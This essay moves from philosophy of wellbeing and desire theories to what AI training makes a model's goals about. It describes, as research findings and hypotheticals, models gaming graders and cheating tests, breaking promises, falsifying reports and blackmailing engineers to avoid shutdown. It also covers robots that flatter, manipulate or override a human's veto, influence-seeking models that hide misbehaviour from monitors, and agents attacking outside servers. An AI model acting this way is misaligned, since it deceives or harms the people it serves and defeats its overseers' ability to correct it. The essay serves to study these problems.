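The pleasure of the person being cared for is her own internal state, not the carer's. A carer who wants her to feel pleasure would therefore have what Williams calls a non-I desire, because "She feels pleasure" doesn't mention the carer. Wentworth notes in *The Pointers Problem* that a person can even value the happiness of someone they have never thought about and don't know exists. Likewise, a carer for a whole ward could have a goal about the feelings of a patient who arrives next week.

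The carer's goal could be about her feeling, her words or its record of her words. If the goal is that its record show her saying she is content, the carer can fulfil it by playing itself an old recording. If the goal is that she say so, the recording would not work, but the sedative would. If the goal is that she feel pleasure, the sedative would not work either, but the more pleasant drug would. Each change moves the goal further from the carer's own memory but still leaves something the carer could alter directly, although by the end it would be altering her instead of itself.

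Whether the pleasant drug counts as wireheading depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer was a hedonist who wanted her to feel pleasure, the carer has achieved the goal. But if the designer was using her pleasure to measure how her life was going, the drug is wireheading, because the carer has tampered with the measure by altering her feelings.

### Wants that are not about her own life

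On the desire theory, something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it. The mother wants to breathe easily, but she also wants a war abroad to end and a man she once met on a train to recover from his illness. If her wellbeing is the fulfilment of all her wants, then a carer devoted to her wellbeing should also try to help end the war and help the man recover, which are odd duties for a carer.

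*A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* (Barrett, 2025) discusses this difficulty, which philosophers call the *scope problem*. People have many sensible, worthwhile desires whose fulfilment doesn't seem to make their own lives any better. The man on the train is Parfit's stranger. Barrett points out that the problem remains even if the mother has wanted him cured for years and hears the news at once, so it doesn't depend on her never hearing of his cure. He also separates the scope problem from that of worthless desires, such as wanting to have exactly 92 friends, which is certainly about one's own life but seems pointless.

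An obvious remedy is to count only desires about oneself. Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, thinks this excludes too much, because if you want your team to win tonight and it does, the evening went well for you in that respect. Mark Overvold had proposed a more exact test in 1980, which roughly counts a desire only if its object logically requires the person to exist at the time. As Barrett says, this test includes too much. A woman can't do her duty unless she exists, so her desire to do it passes the test, even when doing it ruins her.

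### The father and the insurance policy

Overvold thought that desire theories made self-sacrifice impossible. In his example, a father wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college, but his only valuable asset is a large life insurance policy. He kills himself, makes it look like an accident, and his sons go on to have happy lives. Heathwood adds that the father would otherwise have had a long and fairly satisfying life, though with some guilt, and that he knew this when he chose.

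Anyone would call the father's act a sacrifice, but there is an argument that the desire theory can't count it as one. A sacrifice has to be voluntary and informed, and it has to leave the person worse off than some alternative would have. If the father acted voluntarily, the argument goes, he did what he most wanted. If he was also fully informed, then on the desire theory he did what was best for him, so he sacrificed nothing. Several philosophers have complained that this turns the theory into a form of egoism. That egoism would be true by definition, so no experiment like Batson's could confirm or refute it.

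Heathwood replies that the argument works only against theories that rank the father's possible lives by which he would prefer if shown them. A desire theorist can instead add up how well each life fulfils the desires the father would have while living it. Suppose the longer life would last thirty more years, each with eight fulfilled desires and three frustrated ones, for a balance of 150. The life that ends tonight adds almost nothing. He prefers the shorter life, but the longer one is better for him, so he has made a sacrifice.

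This answer relies on the father's death, which cuts off all his later desires. In his 2019 paper, Heathwood gives a case in which nobody dies. You and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza, and you lie that you are full. You crave it all evening but never wish you had chosen differently. Giving it up was selfless, yet you did what you most wanted and lost no later satisfactions by it. Heathwood responds by distinguishing two senses of "want". You wanted to give the slice away in the sense that you were disposed to do it, but you were genuinely attracted to the slice itself. He thinks only desires of the second kind bear on wellbeing, and he believes this distinction also resolves the case of Parfit's addict.

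Used as instructions to a carer, the two kinds of desire theory fail in opposite ways. A carer that asks the patient now which life she prefers has no reason to talk her out of her wants, since she would say no to that, but it would help the father in Overvold's example to die. A carer that adds up fulfilment within each life would stop the father, but it would also have a reason to fill the patient's life with desires that are easy to fulfil. Heathwood's restriction to genuine attraction limits this only a little, because a persistent carer could probably get her genuinely attracted to something easy to provide, such as tea.

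### For whose sake

Barrett's own solution is that a desire has a part that philosophers have overlooked. They usually describe a desire as a relation between an agent A, an object x (the state of affairs wanted) and a strength s. He adds a *target* t, the person for whose sake the agent wants it:

D(A, x, s, t).

A daughter who is up for a prestigious award might accuse her father of wanting her to win for his sake and not for hers. Whichever is true, the father (A) wants her to win (x), and he may want it just as strongly (s). The accusation is about the target of his desire (t), the person for whose sake he wants it. Some desires, such as a desire for there to be beauty in the world, may have no target.

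Someone could object that the father has a different underlying desire in each case, for his own warm glow or for hers, and wants the award only as a means to it. Barrett answers with desires for things that aren't wanted as a means to anything else. If a friend's child is in danger, you can want the child to be safe for the child's sake, for your friend's sake or for nobody's in particular, and in each case want it for no further reason.

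The answer to the scope problem is then that something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it *for her own sake*. The mother presumably wants the man on the train cured for his sake, so his cure does not benefit her. She wants her son to recover for his sake and also for her own, which explains why his recovery is good for both of them. The father in Overvold's example can do what he most wants and still be worse off, because he wants it for his sons' sake.

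If a woman wants, for her own sake, a stranger to be cured, it sounds wrong to say that his cure would benefit her. Barrett thinks it sounds less wrong if she felt a deep connection with the man. Without some such explanation, he says, her desire is just strange, like the desire for 92 friends, and is part of the problem of worthless desires.

A more serious worry is that "for her sake" may mean "because it is good for her", in which case Barrett has explained wellbeing in terms of itself. He replies that people can want something for a person's sake without thinking it will make her better off. A parent can tell a son who is a contented scoundrel, "I want you to be a good man, for your own sake, even if you end up worse off."

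Barrett's idea makes sense of the daughter's accusation, but it would be little help to the carer's designer. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes and doesn't include a target. If two carers both assign 1 to her being cured and 0 to her staying ill, those numbers don't distinguish acting for her sake from acting for her family's. The difference could only appear in the numbers they assign to other outcomes, such as one where the cure makes her miserable and her family happy. Barrett may be right that the target is a basic fact about human desires, but a designer would still have to specify what the carer should do in such cases.

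### A present for Clippy

Clippy, a stock character in discussions of AI, is an artificial agent that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. Someone who wanted to do Clippy a kindness would naturally give it a box of paperclips, made somewhere Clippy will never see. But Clippy wants the paperclips to exist, not to benefit itself or anyone else. There may be nothing that is good *for* Clippy, as opposed to what Clippy wants.

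People usually want things other than their own wellbeing, which puts a benevolent carer in an awkward position. Suppose a mother asks the carer to spend the money for her treatment on her son's schooling. She has thought about it calmly and won't change her mind. A carer that treats her anyway, for her own good, gives her something she wants less than what she asked for. If no objective fact makes health the right thing to give her, the carer is also imposing its designer's opinion on her.

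The carer could instead serve whatever she wants, and whatever everyone else wants too. But then it matters who counts as wanting something. It is much easier to sympathize with a Clippy that consciously hopes for more paperclips than with an unconscious factory that makes them under the control of clever software, although both may have the same goal. Cruel wants are a worse problem. If the carer simply added up everyone's wants, and enough people wanted someone to suffer in a desert that none of them would ever visit, it would have to make someone suffer there.

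So benevolence can't just mean giving people whatever they want, and the benefactor needs some view of what is worth giving. That still leaves a lot of room for other people's views. The carer could refuse to help the sadists, make a few paperclips for the sleepless Clippy, and still pay for the son's schooling, on the grounds that a competent adult may give up her own treatment for her child. A designer who disagrees about the schooling is disagreeing about ethics, so a better definition of "wellbeing" won't settle the dispute.

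### Where the goal is written down

To take a person's wants into account, a carer has to find out what they are, and much of the evidence is in the person's brain. A goal inferred from that evidence need not be about the brain.

Suppose a patient has written her wishes in a letter, given it to a solicitor, and then forgotten the details. Her brain now holds only a pointer to her wishes, the solicitor's name. To learn what she wants, her carer has to read the letter, which is in a safe. In the letter she asks for treatment for her lungs, so the carer's goal is about her lungs and not about the safe. If she had also asked the carer to keep the safe polished, the goal would be partly about the safe, even if the letter were under her pillow. Where a description of the goal is stored doesn't determine what the goal is about, even when the carer can learn the goal only by looking there.

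We can write this as a rule t that reads a utility function out of the world. If E is the world as it is now, then t(E) is the function the carer finds, and the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = [t(E)](o).

The carer reads the letter once and judges every outcome by it. A careless designer might instead write

V(o) = [t(o)](o),

which scores each outcome by whatever the letter says in that outcome. A carer that uses this second formula has a reason to forge a letter that asks for nothing but tea. If t reads her brain and not a letter, it has the same reason to start the evening talks.

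If the carer reads the letter only once, though, it will go on following the old letter even if she changes her mind next spring. Designers presumably want the carer to respect changes she arrives at by herself and ignore changes it has produced, but neither formula distinguishes the two.

### Assistance games

The best-known formal proposal for a machine that has to learn what someone wants comes from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Stuart Russell, one of its authors, later called the set-up an *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and a robot. At each step both act, and both get the same payoff,

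r = R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ),

where s is the state of the world, aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions, and θ is a parameter that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with probabilities for its possible values and revises them by watching what she does.

The paper calls R a reward, but R works more like a utility function, because it scores states and actions and the robot can't simply look up the result. So the robot's goal refers to θ without containing a description of it. *Stable Pointers to Value II* therefore classes such robots as agents that judge plans with their current evaluator, which can be uncertain about what the human wants.

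Because the human and the robot share a payoff, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without the designer adding either as a separate aim. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains the word "cooperative" in this way. The human may even accept a worse outcome today to show the robot what she prefers. Suppose tea is normally worth 5 to the mother and coffee 3, but the carer thinks she probably prefers coffee. Today's tea is stale, as they both know, and worth only 2 to her. If she takes the coffee, the carer learns nothing and brings coffee for the next 30 days, for a total of 3 + 30 × 3 = 93. If she takes the stale tea, which only a tea-lover would do, the carer brings tea for the next 30 days, for a total of 2 + 30 × 5 = 152.

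Earlier methods for inferring what a person wants assumed that she always acts optimally for the task at hand, so they would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the stale tea. But the 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that people may find it easier to do a complicated task well than to teach it well, since a teacher also has to think about how the robot learns.

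The game does not restrict θ to the human's own wellbeing. If she cares more about her son's schooling than about her lungs, the robot also gives more weight to his schooling. In assistance games, the robot therefore serves what she wants, including the wants that cause the scope problem.

### Leaving her a veto

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the idea to a robot that could disable its own off switch. Earlier work had at best made a robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* proposes that the robot should instead treat a human reaching for the switch as evidence that it has misjudged what the human wants.

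*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a robot with three options. It can act, which is worth u to the human, though the robot doesn't know u. It can shut itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can wait and let the human, who knows u, allow the action or stop it.

Suppose the carer is considering a new medicine for the mother that is worth +1 to her with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Giving it without asking has an expected utility of

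0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2,

so the carer would do better to shut itself off. If it asks, and she knows which case she is in, she allows the medicine when it is worth +1 and stops it when it is worth −2. Asking is then worth

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The carer leaves her the veto because her answer gives it information about her wellbeing, which is what it cares about. It has no desire to be switched off and no rule requiring it to obey her.

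If she sometimes gives the wrong answer, asking is worth less. Suppose that she errs with probability e whichever case she is in. Asking is then worth 0.6 − 1.4e, which is still better than shutting off as long as e is below about 0.43. The margin shrinks as the carer grows more confident:

| Chance that the medicine suits her | Value of giving it unasked | Value of asking, if she never errs | Error rate above which asking isn't worthwhile |
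|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |

A carer that is 99 percent sure will override a woman who gets one answer in thirty wrong. This fits the result in the Off-Switch paper that a robot has a positive reason to leave the switch alone provided that the human is "not too irrational". Similarly, in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot never disables the switch if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants, and even then it may not. Since the carer is supposed to be learning, its uncertainty should shrink over the years, and its reason to listen to the woman will shrink too.

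The 2025 paper also assumes that the human and the robot know the same starting probabilities, which it acknowledges is unlikely in practice. It covers only a single exchange between them.

### A wrong model of her

In the veto case, the carer's choice depends on what it believes about the mother. Suppose the medicine has a 0.8 chance of suiting her, and she is lucid and errs 5 percent of the time. Asking her is then worth 0.74. But if the carer mistakes her slow speech for confusion and thinks she errs half the time, it will value asking at 0.2 and give her the medicine without asking, which is worth only 0.4.

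The carer could also misread what she does. If she keeps forgetting her tablets, a carer that assumes her actions reflect what she wants will conclude that she prefers to be ill. If none of the values of θ that its designer allowed for matches what she wants, watching her longer will make it more confident in a wrong one. These are mistakes about her, and they can harm her even though the carer's goal is to give her what she wants.

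### Changing the person who answers

Manipulation is a separate danger, but a robot in a pure assistance game has little reason to manipulate, because the parameter θ is fixed throughout. If the carer charmed the mother into always saying yes to the medicine in the 0.6 case, its expected utility would return to −0.2, whereas an honest question would give 0.6.

Real designers don't have θ, so they have to define "how much she likes the plan" by something the carer can detect, such as whether she says yes. If the carer gets 1 when she approves and 0 otherwise, an honest description of the medicine might score 0.6 on average and a flattering one 0.95, so the carer will flatter her. The carer could also change what she wants. If the goal is to satisfy whatever wants she ends up with, a carer that can make her glad of the medicine even when it makes her ill will score 1 every time.

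Demski calls this the *hard problem of wireheading*. Judging plans with the present evaluator stops an agent from rewriting its own utility function, but any usable definition of what a human wants tends to depend on the human, and the agent can manipulate her. A designer who forbids flattery must next think to forbid sedatives, and then evening talks, much like the engineers who tried to list every video that might fool a bridge classifier.

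### Asking the person she is now

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested in the 2010s that an agent might choose each action by how much its user would approve of that action, without planning ahead to maximise her approval overall. Steven Byrnes explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) that such *approval-directed agents* can be safer because they rely on her judgment before the plan has a chance to change it. An agent that tries to end up with her approval may brainwash her, because she will approve once brainwashed. If she judges the plan as she is now, brainwashing gets a low score, since she would be appalled by it. The carer's plan to talk her out of her wants fails the same test.

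The proposal also requires less knowledge than a full account of the mother's values would. A carer with a very crude model of her can still guess that she wouldn't approve of it killing her.

No person could evaluate every plan the agent considers. Byrnes observes that even one person considers several plans a second, or millions in a year, and that a useful AI system would need billions or trillions of evaluations, with the plans represented in terms no person could read. The agent must therefore use a learned model of the mother's judgement. Demski had already asked how far anyone could trust such a model, and how the agent could compete with systems that plan ahead. If the carer is inventing a treatment that depends on chemistry the mother has never heard of, even an accurate model of her judgement gives no guidance. In a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski adds that people judge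 options too poorly for anyone to want a machine that simply optimises their judgements.

Christiano proposed a family of training methods, Iterated Distillation and Amplification, to deal with these problems. Byrnes doesn't think the methods would work very well, but he wants to keep the idea of approval-direction, and he thinks human pride shows that a mind can work this way. In his example, Alex admires a man called Hugh and knows that Hugh prizes honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval and is sure he could trick Hugh into thinking him honest. But when he considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, feels ashamed and drops the plan. The disapproval he imagines while planning stops him, even though the trick would win Hugh's approval later.

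Byrnes admits that Alex might still cheat if he had strong enough reasons, and that Alex acts on his belief about Hugh, which could be false. One commenter suggests that Alex may instead be afraid of making an enemy if Hugh finds out. Byrnes answers a similar doubt by saying that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will ever know, or that the people they care about most will despise them for it. A few such people are enough for his argument, because he is asking what a brain can do. He offers no plan for building a machine like this and says he doesn't know whether such a plan exists.

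Some people doubt that approval-directed agents are a distinct kind of agent. Issa Rice's notes, *Possibility of act-based agents*, collect sceptics' remarks, one of which is that picking the action with the highest approval is still picking the action with the highest score. If the score comes from a learned model of the mother, an agent that searches hard enough may find actions that the model mistakenly rates highly. Defenders reply that she would disapprove of searching that hard, but they haven't said precisely what the agent should do instead.

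Another commenter asks what would correct the imagined judge if its approval drifted from what is good. Alex can at least check the imagined Hugh against the real one by meeting him. A carer that consults an imagined mother could also check with the real one. But if the imagined mother approves of sedatives, the carer will give them to the real mother, who will then say she is content, so the check won't reveal the mistake.

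## What training makes a system's goal about

The designers of the carer and the treatment program can at least write down a utility function, or a rule for finding one, but developers don't write one into a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. They first train the model to predict text. Then they use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a *grader* (usually another program) scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model ends up with goals, they result from this process, and the developers have to find out afterwards what the goals are about.

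A system can learn to score well without aiming at what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right through each level instead of collecting the coin that earned the reward, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. The agent wasn't aiming at the coin, but there is no reason to think it was aiming at the reward either.

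### What a reward does to a learner

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that a trained agent need not aim at reward, because what a reward does is change the agent. Suppose the hospital's program chooses between two drugs, and a stored number z sets the probability p that it gives drug A:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

In one common kind of reinforcement learning, if the program gives drug A and earns a reward r, the algorithm replaces z with

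z + α × r × (1 − p),

where α is a fixed step size. If z starts at 0, p is 0.5. With r and α both equal to 1, z becomes 0.5 and p rises to about 0.62. The reward determined how far z moved, but the program never received it as an input, and nothing in its memory stands for reward.

In a large network, the algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot is presumably representing trash and bins while it works, so the rewards strengthen habits such as grabbing trash when it sees some. Later it may learn what the button does. It could then press the button itself, but nothing has trained it to care about the button. If it wants the trash put away, it also has a reason not to press, because it can foresee that rewarding itself for pressing buttons would turn it into a robot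 that leaves trash lying around.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches some goal, selecting for reward also selects for reaching that goal. If the goal is the only red object in the room, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for reproductive success, but few people mainly aim to have as many descendants as possible.

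Reward can still become an aim. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought too. In 2022 Turner saw no more reason to expect a system to have thoughts about reward early in training than to have thoughts about the colour of the walls. He has since given up this part of the argument, because a language model is trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. But he still doubts that ordinary training will produce a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward.

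### An agent that reads rewards as evidence

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reached a very different conclusion by studying a different agent, an idealised planner that must infer its goal from what it observes. When its designers like something about the world, they send it a large reward and leave it to work out what they liked.

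Suppose the hospital rewards such a program whenever the boy improves. The program might conclude that what matters is his health, or that what matters is the sending of the reward. No observation can contradict the second hypothesis, just as no label could contradict *Labelled* in the bridge example. If the program moved the clip to a nurse and a reward arrived while the boy got worse, only the hypothesis about his health would have been wrong in its prediction. The program therefore has an incentive to take control of the reward.

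The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* says that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. Cohen asks whether researchers could design agents for which the assumptions don't hold.

The main question is whether a trained model resembles this planner. The planner treats a reward as information about what it should want, while rewards change Turner's robot without it having to interpret them. Turner grants that AIXI would wirehead, but denies that real training leads to anything like AIXI. In 2023 he added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a learned model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.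 It clearly is for a program that learns to predict rewards and then picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

Developers often train language models with the methods Turner had in mind, but the models have learned what rewards are and can reason about how to get them. I don't think either argument can settle what the models aim at.

### Several aims behind the same behaviour

In 2025, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the *behavioural selection model* as a way to predict what training produces. It starts with *cognitive patterns*, meaning habits of thought in a network that drive some of its behaviour. A pattern is more likely to survive training if it makes the model do things that cause training to strengthen it. For a model that writes code, a simplified causal graph looks like this:

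the code works → the tests pass → the grader gives a high reward → training strengthens the pattern → the pattern influences the deployed model → the model can use that influence for other ends

A model could have any of the goals on this graph. Each gives it a reason to write good code during training, but they lead to different choices if someone openly offers it full marks for writing no code.

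| What the model wants | Why it writes good code in training | What it does with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Working code | Good code is what it wants | Declines |
| A high reward | The grader rewards good code | Accepts |
| Influence on the deployed model | Developers keep a model that does well | Declines, if accepting might get it replaced |
| Power to pursue some long-term end | It has to be deployed first | Declines, for the same reason |

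A model might also have a mixture of narrower aims that happen to score well, such as passing tests by any means and telling users what they want to hear.

The goals of writing working code and getting reward stop matching when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose 5 of 100 coding tasks have faulty tests that only a cheat can pass. A model whose goal is working code scores 95 and one whose goal is reward scores 100, so training favours the second. Developers can narrow this gap with *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that it may exploit the tests. A model that follows its developers' wishes will then exploit the tests too, so its obedience doesn't lower its score.

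The behavioural selection model doesn't predict which of several equally successful aims will emerge. That depends on which are easy for a network to learn or were already there before reinforcement learning. Critics also pointed out that it omits what happens when a system reflects on its own aims, and the model's author agrees that reflection might be the most important cause.

### From reward-seekers to fitness-seekers

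A *reward-seeker* chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who find reward-seekers plausible should also worry about other *fitness-seekers*. A fitness-seeker wants its own pattern of thought to succeed in selection, or wants a close cause of that success, such as reward.

One kind cares only about the return on its present action. The return at step t is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, with later ones discounted:

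Gₜ = rₜ + γ × rₜ₊₁ + γ² × rₜ₊₂ + …

If the rewards are 1, 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the three actions have returns of 1.81, 0.9 and 1. When developers give one reward at the end and don't discount it, every action has the same return, so this system behaves like one that wants reward for the whole episode. The two systems can behave differently if developers score each action separately. Redwood Research thinks the narrower aim may be safer, since it would be nearly impossible to seize power with a single action.

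Another kind of model, the *influence-seeker*, wants to shape the deployed model's behaviour and will give up reward to do so, which makes it harder to detect than a reward-seeker. In what Redwood Research calls an *honest test*, developers truthfully offer a model full control over its own training on an isolated computer, to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers won't deploy it afterwards. An influence-seeker should refuse, as would a model that simply wanted to do its work, so refusal is evidence against reward-seeking but not against influence-seeking.

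Even a reward-seeker may refuse an offer if it suspects a trick. If developers respond to a failed test by training the model to pass, they may teach it only to disbelieve such offers, or they may end up with an influence-seeker. Redwood Research worries that competition will push companies to do this anyway, because faults make a model hard to sell only when they are visible.

These goals refer to the agent itself, like the goal of the mother who wants to be the one who makes her child well. Two copies of a reward-seeker want different things, since each wants its own reward. If one copy monitors the other for misbehaviour, it will probably report what it sees, because it gains nothing by protecting the other. An influence-seeking copy might keep quiet, since its report could lead the developers to withdraw the model that both copies run on.

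None of this shows that fitness-seekers exist. Redwood Research expects them mainly because they have one simple aim that works in every task. A schemer, which wants power for some long-term end, must also reason that doing well in training serves that end. If the model never has to use this reasoning, it may weaken during training.

### When thinking about the grader pays

A toy model from 2026 makes the argument about simplicity more precise. Suppose a language model reasons about its grader in a fraction p of its attempts. Its average reward is a in those attempts and b in the others, so its expected reward is

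p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Let p be 0.01, a be 0.8 and b be 0.5. Thinking about the grader pays well, but the model rarely does it. If a stored number like z above controls each quantity, training pushes up the one behind p at a rate of

p(1 − p)(a − b) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.003.

It pushes up the one behind b, the model's ordinary skill at the task, at a rate of

(1 − p) × b(1 − b) = 0.99 × 0.25, or about 0.25.

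Training pushes the model toward skill at the task more than 80 times as strongly as toward thinking about the grader. The model soon gets good at the task, and thinking about the grader stops helping before it becomes common.

Suppose developers train the model on 1,000 different tasks. If thinking about the grader carries over fully between tasks but skill doesn't carry over at all, the small pushes toward thinking about the grader add up to about 3, which is 12 times the push on any single skill. Reward-seeking can then spread. In simulations, this takes more tasks when the model starts out less likely to think about reward. This is worrying for language models because developers train them on a very wide range of tasks.

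Real skills do carry over between tasks, and one critic noted that arithmetic helps with many tasks without being about reward. Another wanted the toy model to account for how hard each strategy is to learn, since skill is hard to learn and reward-seeking might reach the same performance much more easily. Another objection was that the toy model blurs the difference between planning ahead and thinking about the grading process, since a robot could plan ahead to put trash away without thinking about a grader. The toy model also sorts every attempt into one of two kinds, and nobody has yet shown that its quantities predict what happens in a real training run.

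### Telling the model what the grader likes

In the belief drug example, a mother who wants her son to recover would choose differently from one who wants to believe in his recovery. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did something similar with language models by creating cases where a grader's supposed preferences conflicted with those of users or developers.

The researchers couldn't describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, because models often recognise a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. So the researchers changed what the models believed, by generating thousands of fake memos, news articles and textbook pages and training the models on them until they absorbed the claims as background knowledge.

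They trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, for instance, OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If R is how often a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

R(grader prefers double, leadership single) − R(grader prefers single, leadership double).

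A model that follows the grader might use them 90 percent of the time in one case and 10 percent in the other, a gap of 80 points. The gap would be negative for a model that follows leadership and about 0 for one that ignores both. The documents have to mention both parties because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it and adopt it for the users' sake.

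To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or leadership, respectively. The method usually identified the right party, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that version learning its role only weakly.

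They then tested four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the models grew from the early snapshots to the late ones, though the evidence was mixed on some sets. The models' preferences among users, leadership and an invented European law changed much less, so the grader's growing influence is unlikely to be just a result of the late snapshots absorbing documents better.

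The most striking test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using it. With about 300 attempts in each case, the models broke their promise this often:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
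| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An evaluation that tested only the late snapshot that believed the grader rewarded honesty would have found a fairly honest model. However many promises it kept under that belief, the evaluation would not have revealed that its good behaviour depended on what it thought the grader rewarded. The results were similar in a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

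The experiment shows that, at least on this task, the late snapshot's choices didn't depend only on finishing the work or on what it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted. It doesn't show that the snapshot wants reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, and a model could be sensitive because it wants high scores or because high scores protect some other aim. The 78 points also come from a single kind of task, and the o3 that OpenAI released had further training.

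Looking inside a model can add to such evidence. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the model never mentioned one. When Anthropic weakened the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. As with the Othello network, this is stronger evidence than just finding the representation, but it doesn't show whether the model was using the representation as an aim or as a means.

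### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking is the most visible sign that a model's aims may have gone wrong, but it does not by itself show what those aims are. A model that writes the expected answers into its code may want a high score, or it may have learned just one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, and have no wider interest in graders. Researchers can tell these apart only by looking at what else changes when a model learns to cheat.

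Højmark and colleagues tested two openly available models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed coding tasks. They measured how far the models followed the grader's supposed preference for how to write a list, which has nothing to do with cheating. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Learning to cheat therefore made both models more responsive to the grader in general, though the effect was much larger in gpt-oss-120b.

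In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on coding tasks that it could exploit. They then gave it new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3 to 38 percent on one set of tasks, but only slightly on two others. They found almost none of the broad, blatant malice that other experiments had produced by training models on narrow bad behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 work in which training on open cheating did make models behave worse in unrelated situations. The difference may come from the models or the kind of training, and a developer can't tell from the cheating rate alone whether a model has learned only to cheat or has also become worse in other ways.

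### Values in writing

Developers also write down what they want their models to value, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. These documents can present helpfulness as valuable in itself or as something that follows from care for the people who need help. The difference is like that between the mother who wants to make her son well and the one who wants him to be well. A model that valued being helpful for its own sake would lose something if people learned to manage without its help, but a model that helped because it cared about them would have no reason to mind.

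A sentence in a constitution can give a model either goal only through training, just as the word "lungs" doesn't by itself make a variable stand for lungs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up cases in which AI models had taken harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Khursheed and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that explaining the reasons behind rules can help good behaviour carry over to new situations.

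Khursheed and colleagues then tested whether the reasons still matter once rewards favor breaking a constitution's rules. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. The first gave no reasons. The second said the model must follow the rules because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America, so that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. This makes avoiding harm an instrumental value.

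The training did give the models new preferences, such as choosing American companies, and when the researchers asked why, the models gave the reasons they had learned. The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Over 60 rounds of this training, the original gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers rose from 8 percent to 82 percent. The models with constitutions had reached 60 percent by then, and after 120 rounds they were about as harmful as the original. A model trained without the rule against harm resisted about as well as the others, so that rule can't have caused the delay. Changing the reasons given in a constitution made little difference.

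Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, the models reasoned in writing that their rules didn't apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this before only 34 percent of its harmful answers. A model can therefore keep citing a rule that no longer guides its behavior. Outside the laboratory, OpenAI agents attacked another company's servers in 2026 even though they had noted in their reasoning that this was out of bounds.

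The experiment used one small model, with one round of character training per constitution, and the researchers rewarded the bad behaviour on purpose. They also didn't compare valuing helpfulness with caring about people, and loyalty to a country may be a poor substitute for either. Some effects of the character training did last. After learning to cheat at coding, the models trained on constitutions cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks, such as writing a thank-you note that earns points for every word like "grateful".
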